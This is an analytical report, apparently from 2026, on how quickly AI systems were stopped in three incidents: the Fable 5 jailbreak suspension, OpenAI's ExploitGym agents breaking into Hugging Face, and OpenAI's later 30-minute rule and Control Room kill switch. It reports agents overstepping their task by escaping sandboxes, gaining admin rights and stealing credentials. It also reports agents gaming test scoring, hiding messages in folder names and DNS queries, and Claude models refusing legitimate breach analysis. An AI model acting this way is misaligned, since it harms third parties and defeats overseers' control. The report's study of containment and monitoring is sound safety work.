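| June 11, night | Amazon calls officials about the jailbreak | Axios |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to pull the model | A US official, in Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
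| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order | Anthropic |
| June 12, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension | IsDown |
| June 12, 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | IsDown |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable 5 by this time | Axios |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic |

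The government made the decision, and Anthropic turned the models off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to a US official cited in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Its text didn't require a shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The same US official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night to point out that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

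Anthropic might have kept the models running for some customers if it had already known who was American. An operator can shut off a service for one group of users only if its systems can already identify that group. Two weeks later, Anthropic could work from a list when the question was which organisations could be trusted with Mythos 5. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", who got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 back.

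### Was the alarm worth a shutdown?

Under the pausing rule, the two sides disagreed about how much harm a pause would prevent. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak was real but argued that stopping Fable 5 would prevent almost no harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it.

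These tests come from an interested party, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

Officials worried about what else the technique might unlock. One told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. After the shutdown, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested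 both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. The case for a worldwide shutdown depends on a danger that the government hasn't described in public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited military-intelligence uses without explaining which ones the models made possible. Business Today (2026) relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group with ties to China had gained access to Mythos. If that suspicion contributed to the order, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for it, and Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't settle whether the order was justified.

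The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had heard nothing of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand, whereas officials describe hours of fruitless talks beforehand. A source close to the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself. The timing of the warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also uncertain, since PBS dates it to Friday rather than Thursday night.

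The government also made its decision without the usual checks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. Skipping a review saves time in an emergency. But the shutdown mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers rather than the people who decided on it, and a review is one of the few places where somebody might have brought up that harm.

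Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which could shorten such arguments. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. However, it sets no time limit for confirming severity, which was the subject of the argument in June.

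### What customers fell back on

Most customers could turn to another Claude model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and said that Opus 4.8 and other Claude models still worked. Notion, which makes workplace software, lets customers build agents and choose the model behind them. At 11:04 p.m. Eastern time, it announced that agents set to use Fable 5 would switch to Opus 4.8 (Pingoru, *Notion incident*, 2026). At the web-hosting company Netlify, requests to Fable 5 simply failed. Netlify posted its notice at 4:25 the next morning (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026), so some customers may have learned of the change from their own broken software.

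An automatic switch to another model keeps agents working, but it is a small untested change made for thousands of customers at once. They may never have tried the replacement model on the same work. Opus 4.8 might fail halfway through a task that Fable 5 could finish, and instructions tuned to one model can produce different results with another.

The substitute also has to handle the extra traffic. If two models each handle 40% of an operator's requests and one disappears, the load on the other may double within the hour. IsDown's list of Anthropic outages shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 starting 73 minutes after the suspension notice. A rush of displaced users may have caused them, but the list gives no cause and Opus 4.8 had had similar trouble earlier that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

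Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously." Legion was asking a court to block the order, so it had every reason to describe the damage as severe, and it can't have depended on Fable 5 for more than three days. Customers who had built on a model for a year would have had much more to lose. No source gives a figure for the total cost.

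### What had changed when Fable 5 came back

Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards and, as far as its account shows, did not change the model itself. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This stop is much narrower than the one in June because it applies to individual requests. When the classifier blocks one, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

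Anthropic acknowledged that after the repair the classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. Subscribers could also spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and then had to pay for it separately. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reports that when a benchmarking group, BridgeMind, reran its tests, the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The group blamed the classifier for handing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these scores, but the explanation is consistent with what Anthropic said it had changed.

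Anthropic hasn't said how long the classifier took to build, and the suspension included weeks of negotiation with several agencies. The 18 days are therefore a poor guide to how fast a company can repair a safeguard.

### Comparing the three

| | First to notice | Detection time | Decision time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Some testers before launch, then users | Up to three days | Hours for the prompt edit, about a day for the rollback | About 24 hours for the rollback |
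| Grok, July 2025 | Not stated, probably users | Overnight at most | Several hours | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's researchers | About two days after launch, with no known harm | Less than a day | About 3.5 hours to the notice, 4.5 until users had lost access |

These figures are rough. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints about GPT-4o before the rollback, so the first alarm probably came before the Sunday when OpenAI made its decision. With Fable 5, Amodei and Lutnick spent some of the time after the order on the phone, so it is hard to separate the time spent executing the stop from the time spent disputing it. Anthropic may be able to cut off a model much faster than it did that night.

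Even so, the slow stages are fairly clear. About five days passed between the first release of the GPT-4o update and the end of the rollback. An instant rollback would have shortened this by one day, and noticing the problem on Friday would have shortened it by two. At xAI, noticing the problem and deciding what to do took nearly all of the 16 hours, since switching off a feature is normally quick.

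Outsiders played a large part in raising the alarm because they could see the faults. Anyone could read Grok's replies, and ChatGPT's users could tell that it was flattering them. Outsiders can't see what an agent does inside a company's own network, so its operator has to notice problems without their help.

None of the three systems was reported to have resisted being stopped or to have acted beyond its service. Each answered requests that came through its operator's own servers, so the operator could stop it by blocking those requests. Agents that customers had built on Fable 5 may have been in the middle of longer tasks when it was withdrawn, but no published account describes what happened to them.

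## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went far beyond the work OpenAI had given them and carried on for days before the company noticed. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards in internal tests of hacking ability, not in a public product, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The fullest outside review is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking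 switched off. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the public product behaves.

Each agent in the test, ExploitGym, gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string. Of the 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any OpenAI model, and some are impossible. OpenAI isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could all fetch software packages from a shared server running a product called Artifactory. Agents stuck on hopeless tasks used this server as a message board and a route to the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test solutions, while METR thinks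 they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

The chronology of OpenAI's response below comes mainly from the company's technical report. METR had no mandate to assess the safeguards or the response, so nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Times are in UTC.

### Two early warnings

On May 12, an agent in a training run left the first message on the server, a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. On May 26, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said what the team did about it.

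This was probably the easiest moment to intervene. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of the persistent model's training to June 11. During training, the new model could use the same server and read the notes that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed this model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and passed each other data they weren't supposed to share. Some earned rewards for doing so, which reinforces the behavior. Closing the flaw and deleting the notes before June 11 would have removed at least one place where the model could learn this behavior.

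The next warning came on June 27, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package server. A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for services it can reach. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

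OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alarm about hacking doesn't stand out, and a port sweep could easily have looked like a clumsy attempt at the assigned task. But the instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one target, and neither the message board nor the movement through the network was part of that task.

The pausing rule favours stopping here, because pausing an internal test delays a research result but cuts off no customers. Even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. The staff may also have thought the possible harm was small. They apparently hadn't discovered that the agents were already administrators, because OpenAI first describes finding this on July 5. If they had paused the run and kept looking, they could have found it a week earlier.

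Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from new runs that OpenAI launched on July 7. Continuing the investigation would have helped if it had delayed those launches.

### The July repair

Late on July 4 the agents sent so much traffic to the package server that it became unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and by 19:50 that day responders had opened a security incident. The outage led to the investigation that the June warning had not prompted.

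This time the responders found an administrator account that no employee had made and plug-ins that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, saved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after the security incident was opened. Over those two days OpenAI stopped giving new jobs the shared password that agents had exploited, blocked the parts of the server that contained the known flaw and restricted the requests that agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

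The repair appeared to work, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed at 12:56 on July 6. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 and, by METR's account, launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached a public website. By then the rebuilt server had been online for 47 hours, and the earliest run in METR's data had started only about three hours earlier.

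OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another. The server still had to fetch packages from outside and accept requests from every agent, so one more flaw was enough to let the agents out again. The three failed attempts on July 6 were weak evidence of safety because they showed only that certain requests no longer worked.

The rebuild also wiped the old messages, but, like the edit to GPT-4o's instructions, it couldn't undo a model's training. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed. By 16:01 on July 8, agents were writing to each other again, this time in folder names.

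OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or grasp its significance when they made the repair. Yet responders had identified the board on June 27. If that finding had reached the people planning the restart, they could have asked whether the agents could communicate again. Instead, the work seems to have focused on the flaw that had made the agents administrators.

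### Was it reasonable to restart?

Knight's engineers tried their repair while the system was running. OpenAI had already taken the server offline and paused some evaluations, so the hasty decision was to restart. The formula for repairs still applies if keeping the system off counts as stopping it.

Some invented figures show how a team that thinks it is fixing an outage can reach a sensible decision that is badly wrong for the problem it actually has. Suppose that keeping the hacking tests off for two more weeks, while engineers attack the rebuilt server themselves, does 1 unit of harm by delaying research, and that restarting does none if the repair holds. If OpenAI expected a failed repair to cause another outage, with perhaps 2 units of harm, restarting made sense as long as the repair was more likely than not to hold. If a failure could mean a break-in at another company, with perhaps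 50 units of harm, the repair needed a 98% chance of holding.

OpenAI could also have restarted with fewer agents. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the main board, at most a few percent. At that rate, roughly 5 to 30 agents in a trial of 500 would have used it, though perhaps fewer, because many agents joined only after finding a board that others had started. Somebody would also have had to watch the trial's outgoing traffic. Nobody seems to have watched outgoing traffic closely on July 8, when the whole batch was running.

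### From internet access to the break-in

Just over three days passed between the renewed internet access and the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's chronology lists no alarm during that time.

Stopping the agents became harder each day. On July 8 OpenAI could have cut them off by disconnecting its own package server. On July 9 they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On July 10 they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Ending the run that found the credentials would no longer have been enough, because other agents could now use them.

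At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, a dataset that an agent had uploaded caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal its internal settings, including passwords. Agents ran their first command there at 16:07, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

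OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI had also been alerted in June and had let the run continue, so an earlier alarm would have helped only if OpenAI had made a different decision this time.

A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on July 12, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but couldn't establish the cause. OpenAI's chronology doesn't mention the stoppage, so it probably wasn't a deliberate response.

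The attack slowed but didn't end. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The remaining agents collected more credentials on the afternoon of July 12 and copied private source code early the next morning. They didn't need the coordinators for this, because the board still held the stolen credentials and the instructions for using them. Killing the most active agents in such a group may not stop the rest.

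The agent's own behavior, not either company's emergency response, kept the damage from being worse. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, observed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it chose a setting that only simulates the result. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

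### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on Monday, July 13, without knowing who was behind it. The last action in its records took place at 14:14, after the company had cut network access. Detecting the intrusion, deciding how to respond and carrying out the response took about two and a half days from the first successful attack.

Much of that was detection. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts were ranked too low and nobody connected them in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences had blocked many attempts over several days without anyone responding. Blocked attempts are easy to ignore because the defence seems to have worked, but these agents went on to try something else. An AI-assisted system that compares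 security signals eventually flagged the intrusion.

The timing may also have mattered, since the agents moved through the network over a weekend. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also asked Modal to lock the agents out of the application they were using as a base. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no way to switch them off.

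In the transcripts, METR saw agents discover that their credentials no longer worked. One agent attributed the errors to maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait for the service to recover. An agent like that would have returned if Hugging Face had overlooked a working credential, so the company needed a complete list of what the agents had stolen.

That list was difficult to compile because the agents had encoded and encrypted much of their traffic. As noze reports, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that full decoding revealed. Hugging Face first gave the analysis to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of it because their safeguards couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. It now advises other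 companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### The alarm of July 19

OpenAI's agents kept running after Hugging Face had locked them out. On the morning of July 13 they had used another flaw to become administrators of the rebuilt package server, and nobody at OpenAI had noticed.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and said it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI, which didn't yet suspect its own models, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. (Willison dates the contact to July 16.)

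The alarm that led to the shutdown was a separate one, raised on Sunday, July 19, when a security tool noticed unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. That day, agents running on a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to become administrators again. Stopping the persistent model after the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have stopped these agents, although removing the leftover keys might have.

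| Time | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | The security tool raises the alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of their container and take full control of the machine underneath |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
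| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents, which gained some of their most dangerous access in that time. The 956 secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

At 12:03, however, the responders didn't know which of OpenAI's many research jobs was responsible, and they connected the alarm to ExploitGym only later. An immediate stop would therefore have had to be broad. They could have taken the package server offline, as OpenAI had done two weeks earlier. Like disconnecting Knight's router, this required no diagnosis. It would have interrupted other research that relied on the server, and it wouldn't have removed access the agents already had elsewhere. But given an unexplained intruder on a server that agents had taken over earlier that month, losing a few hours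 of research seems minor.

All three alarms at OpenAI, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came on a weekend. With so few cases this may be chance, but agents keep working when most of the staff who could stop them are at home.

### Containment on July 20

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down 6 pods (groups of programs running together) that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had set up. They also fixed the flaws that had let the agents gain control.

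Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It initially denied all outgoing network access to jobs in the research environment where the tests ran, and it cut off the package server there before removing it. These measures went much further than the July repair and didn't depend on knowing every flaw in the server, because the agents could no longer reach it.

The responders had meanwhile found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI realised from this that both companies were investigating the same agents.

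### Why the complete shutdown took days

By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. On July 29, almost ten days after the alarm, it found and shut down one more version from the family, a little-used checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).

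OpenAI doesn't explain the delay, but its report contains some likely reasons. The company had no tool that could find and halt evaluations across all its systems by type of job, agent or task, and was still building one when it published the report in late August. Without such a tool, staff presumably had to search different systems for jobs and ask the teams that ran them.

Staff also had a lot to search for, because a research model exists as many checkpoints, and other researchers may have trained new models from them or copied them elsewhere. OpenAI had to move the checkpoints to restricted storage and remove the available copies from their original locations. It then began changing the encryption keys. The checkpoint that turned up on July 29, six days after staff had reported the model family shut down, handled little traffic, so a search for busy jobs could easily have missed it.

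OpenAI may have delayed the full shutdown partly by choice. It stopped the evaluation first, then restricted the network, and only later shut down the whole model family. Once the agents had lost internet access and ExploitGym was blocked, the remaining jobs were much less dangerous, and responders had reason to preserve evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI hasn't said when it decided to shut down the family, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay was spent deciding and how much was spent carrying out the decision.

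The extra days added little risk if the containment of July 20 was sound. But OpenAI had also believed on July 7 that its research environment was contained, and the agents escaped within hours. Until July 29, OpenAI was relying on new network restrictions to control a checkpoint it didn't know was available.

### Late detection and late notification

On July 20, nine days after the first successful attack on Hugging Face, people outside OpenAI first learned that its models were responsible. Nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the connection. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

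Other people affected may have waited longer to be told. On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services. Forlini reports that the company said it would notify the services' owners directly. OpenAI had found at least one of these accounts by July 20, so some owners may have waited more than a week to hear about it.

The two kinds of delay have different remedies. A rule requiring OpenAI to warn victims within a day of discovering an attack wouldn't have helped Hugging Face during the break-in, because OpenAI didn't know about it. Only better monitoring, or acting on the earlier warnings, could have helped then. The rule might have let the owners of the other accounts change their passwords sooner.

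Operators can also detect a problem sooner if victims notify them faster. Hugging Face went public three days after cutting the agents off, and the two companies were in contact by July 17. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs by then and told OpenAI, OpenAI would have had about two days to stop the agents before they read its secrets on July 19.

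## OpenAI's thirty-minute rule and its Control Room

On August 18, 2026, about four weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI announced a rule for serious alarms in its research systems. Responders have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On November 9 it announced Control Room, a kill switch that cuts a research job off from its model within 35 seconds. Together, these measures limit the time it takes to decide on a pause and carry it out, but neither takes effect until a monitor or a person notices that something is wrong.

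### From a suspicion to a page

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of its most advanced models and the training of those models. It didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider monitoring system that covers all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI hadn't yet released, the system covers all tool use.

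The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the agent's reasoning and tool actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors.

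The investigators read the whole sequence of actions because a single action can look harmless. OpenAI earlier described a long-running model that spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, and then used the flaw to upload code to GitHub.

The August announcement contains two 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, so up to an hour can pass between the first flag and the pause. If the monitoring system had flagged that model's hour-long search as it began, OpenAI could have met both limits and still paused the run only as the model got out.

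### Pausing unless the alarm is false

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using the message board and let the run continue. Someone would have had to argue successfully for stopping it, and nobody did. The August rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The June responders could hardly have proved that the agents' behaviour was harmless, so the rule would have required them to pause the run.

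Unlike the simple pausing rule, OpenAI's rule doesn't require responders to estimate how likely the alarm is to be true, because any real doubt after half an hour is enough reason to pause. This amounts to assuming that the possible harm is far greater than the harm from pausing, which is usually reasonable for research jobs. If a break-in at another company would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, even a 0.2% chance of a break-in justifies the pause. The rule also protects against wishful estimates by people who want their experiment to finish.

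Under the rule, the burden shifts only after the monitoring system has classed the activity as a likely violation of a critical boundary, so the old default stays in place if the system underestimates the danger. The alarms of June 27 and July 19 came from ordinary security tools, and it isn't clear whether the rule would have applied to them. OpenAI has promised a framework that covers both security signals and model behaviour.

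OpenAI is also a little vague about who has the authority to stop the activity. It expects "those teams" to pause it, which could leave three teams waiting for one another. In its technical report, the company promises to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

OpenAI was building infrastructure to end evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond within a short period, because a rule about what responders must prove doesn't help if none of them answers the page. It hasn't specified the period, and the technical report describes the plan only for evaluations, not for training runs.

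### The alarm of September 20

The new procedure soon had a real test. On September 20, during a training run, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used DNS queries to contact an outside chatbot. Networks often allow such queries while blocking other traffic, and a program can hide a message in the name it looks up.

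The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. September 20 was a Sunday, so the quick response is encouraging. In July, the alarm that led to the shutdown came more than 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

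The run was still going when the review began, and no public account gives the time it stopped. If the responders followed the rule and used the full 30 minutes, they would have paused the run about 45 minutes after the breach. The published times support OpenAI's claims about detection and paging, but they don't show how quickly its staff decided or acted. They also come from OpenAI itself and cover only one incident.

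OpenAI went on to pause training of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet.

### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room gives OpenAI what it lacked in July, a central register of research jobs and a way to refuse any of them further model output. A job might be a training experiment, a test or a data-processing task. It gets its output from inference engines, which run the model on the chips. ETV Bharat sets out the sequence:

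1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job sends this identifier with each request for model output.
4. Before fulfilling a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
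5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code, which is still running, requests more output. The engine checks again, finds that the job has no permission and refuses.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because research code is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas the engines share a small number of uniform code paths. A stop command inside each job would work reliably only if every researcher had written it correctly. The agents, which in July took control of machines beneath their sandboxes, might also be able to reach it.

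One order can stop a job spread over several models and many engines, because they all check the same identifier. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the stop doesn't rely on the job ending itself properly. However, an engine set up outside the system wouldn't make the check and would keep answering. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running that way.

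### Where the 35 seconds come from

The delay comes from caching. When an engine receives permission for a job, it stores that permission for a short time instead of checking again at every request. If the stop order arrives just after an engine renews its permission, the engine can continue until that permission expires.

OpenAI uses the cache to cope with the volume of requests. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 engines each serve 20 jobs and together receive 100,000 requests a second. Without a cache, Control Room would have to handle 100,000 checks a second. If each engine keeps a job's permission for 30 seconds, the number of checks falls to about 670 a second.

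A job that uses one engine will often stop sooner than the 35-second maximum. With hundreds of engines, at least one will probably have renewed its permission just before the order, so the whole job will likely take close to the full 35 seconds to stop. A check made before a request doesn't by itself interrupt an answer already in progress, so engines would also have to cut off long answers or keep answers short to stay within the limit.

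OpenAI says in its blog post, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*, that it is working to reduce the delay to zero. One way would be for Control Room to send stop orders directly to the engines, with expiring permissions as a backup in case an order got lost. This would save little time while people still take up to half an hour to decide, since 35 seconds is about 2% of half an hour.

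### When Control Room itself breaks

Control Room fails closed, meaning that if an error or an attack takes the service down, the engines deny all requests until it recovers. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on the most advanced models when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

If jobs continued whenever an engine couldn't reach Control Room, anyone who could knock the service offline could disable the kill switch. In July, agents had overloaded the package server, apparently without meaning to. Under this design, a similar overload of Control Room would have removed the means of stopping them.

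However, a fault in Control Room can halt research across the company. Suppose Control Room works 99.9% of the time and an hour without model output costs $1 million in idle chips and lost work (invented figures). It would be down for almost nine hours a year, which would cost about $9 million. A faulty update to Control Room could stop every job at once, so OpenAI has the same reason as CrowdStrike to release changes in stages. Long outages would also tempt staff to build a way around the check.

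Failing closed offers no protection if Control Room keeps working but returns wrong answers. The July agents forged administrator tokens for the package server. An agent with similar power over Control Room could restore its own permission, and the engines would not detect a problem.

### What carries on after a stop

Control Room doesn't detect trouble. It acts on orders from people and monitors, and it can't undo what an agent did before the order.

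The job's surrounding code also keeps running, and programs an agent has installed elsewhere can too. At Hugging Face, one agent planted a script that checked for new commands every five seconds and carried them out. If that agent's model had been cut off, the script could still have run commands that were waiting or that another agent sent.

A stopped job might get model output from another source. The model in the September incident had contacted an outside chatbot, and Control Room cannot stop another company's engines. Network controls would have to block this route. Copies of the weights on machines outside OpenAI's infrastructure would also run without needing Control Room's permission.

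As announced, the system covers research, not public products such as ChatGPT. Raj reports that OpenAI's public services are more centralised and already have systems for taking models down. The day-long rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 doesn't show how fast those systems work, because OpenAI was replacing the model while keeping the service open.

### Twenty-six minutes on July 11

The attack on Hugging Face shows how these delays compare with the speed of agents. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, one of Hugging Face's servers first disclosed its internal settings to an agent. OpenAI found that credentials from Hugging Face's live systems appeared on the agents' message board at 05:04. The table assumes that a monitor detected suspicious activity at 04:38 and that Control Room took its full 35 seconds, which the table rounds up to a minute.

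| Response | Output stops by | Compared with the sharing at 05:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop order | 04:39 | 25 minutes before |
| Alert after 15 minutes, automatic stop | 04:54 | 10 minutes before |
| Alert after 30 minutes, immediate stop order | 05:09 | 5 minutes after |
| Alert after 15 minutes, 30 minutes of checking | 05:24 | 20 minutes after |
| Alert after 30 minutes, 30 minutes of checking | 05:39 | 35 minutes after |

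Control Room is easily fast enough here, but the 30-minute rule is too slow. A late stop would still have been useful, since the agents didn't run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. But after 05:04, OpenAI would have had to stop every job whose agents could read the board, and Hugging Face would have had to replace the credentials.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have raised the alarm much earlier. It replayed the recorded activity through them, and Business Today reports that they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, over 30 hours before the breach. With that much warning, there would have been time for half an hour of checking.

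This is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company had already studied the attack closely. Agents first reached the internet on July 8, more than three days before the breach. A lead of just over 30 hours fits better with a later escape, on the night of July 9, when an agent took control of the machine its sandbox ran on and then got past the network controls. If the replay refers to that escape, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first one.

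### Activity the monitors couldn't see

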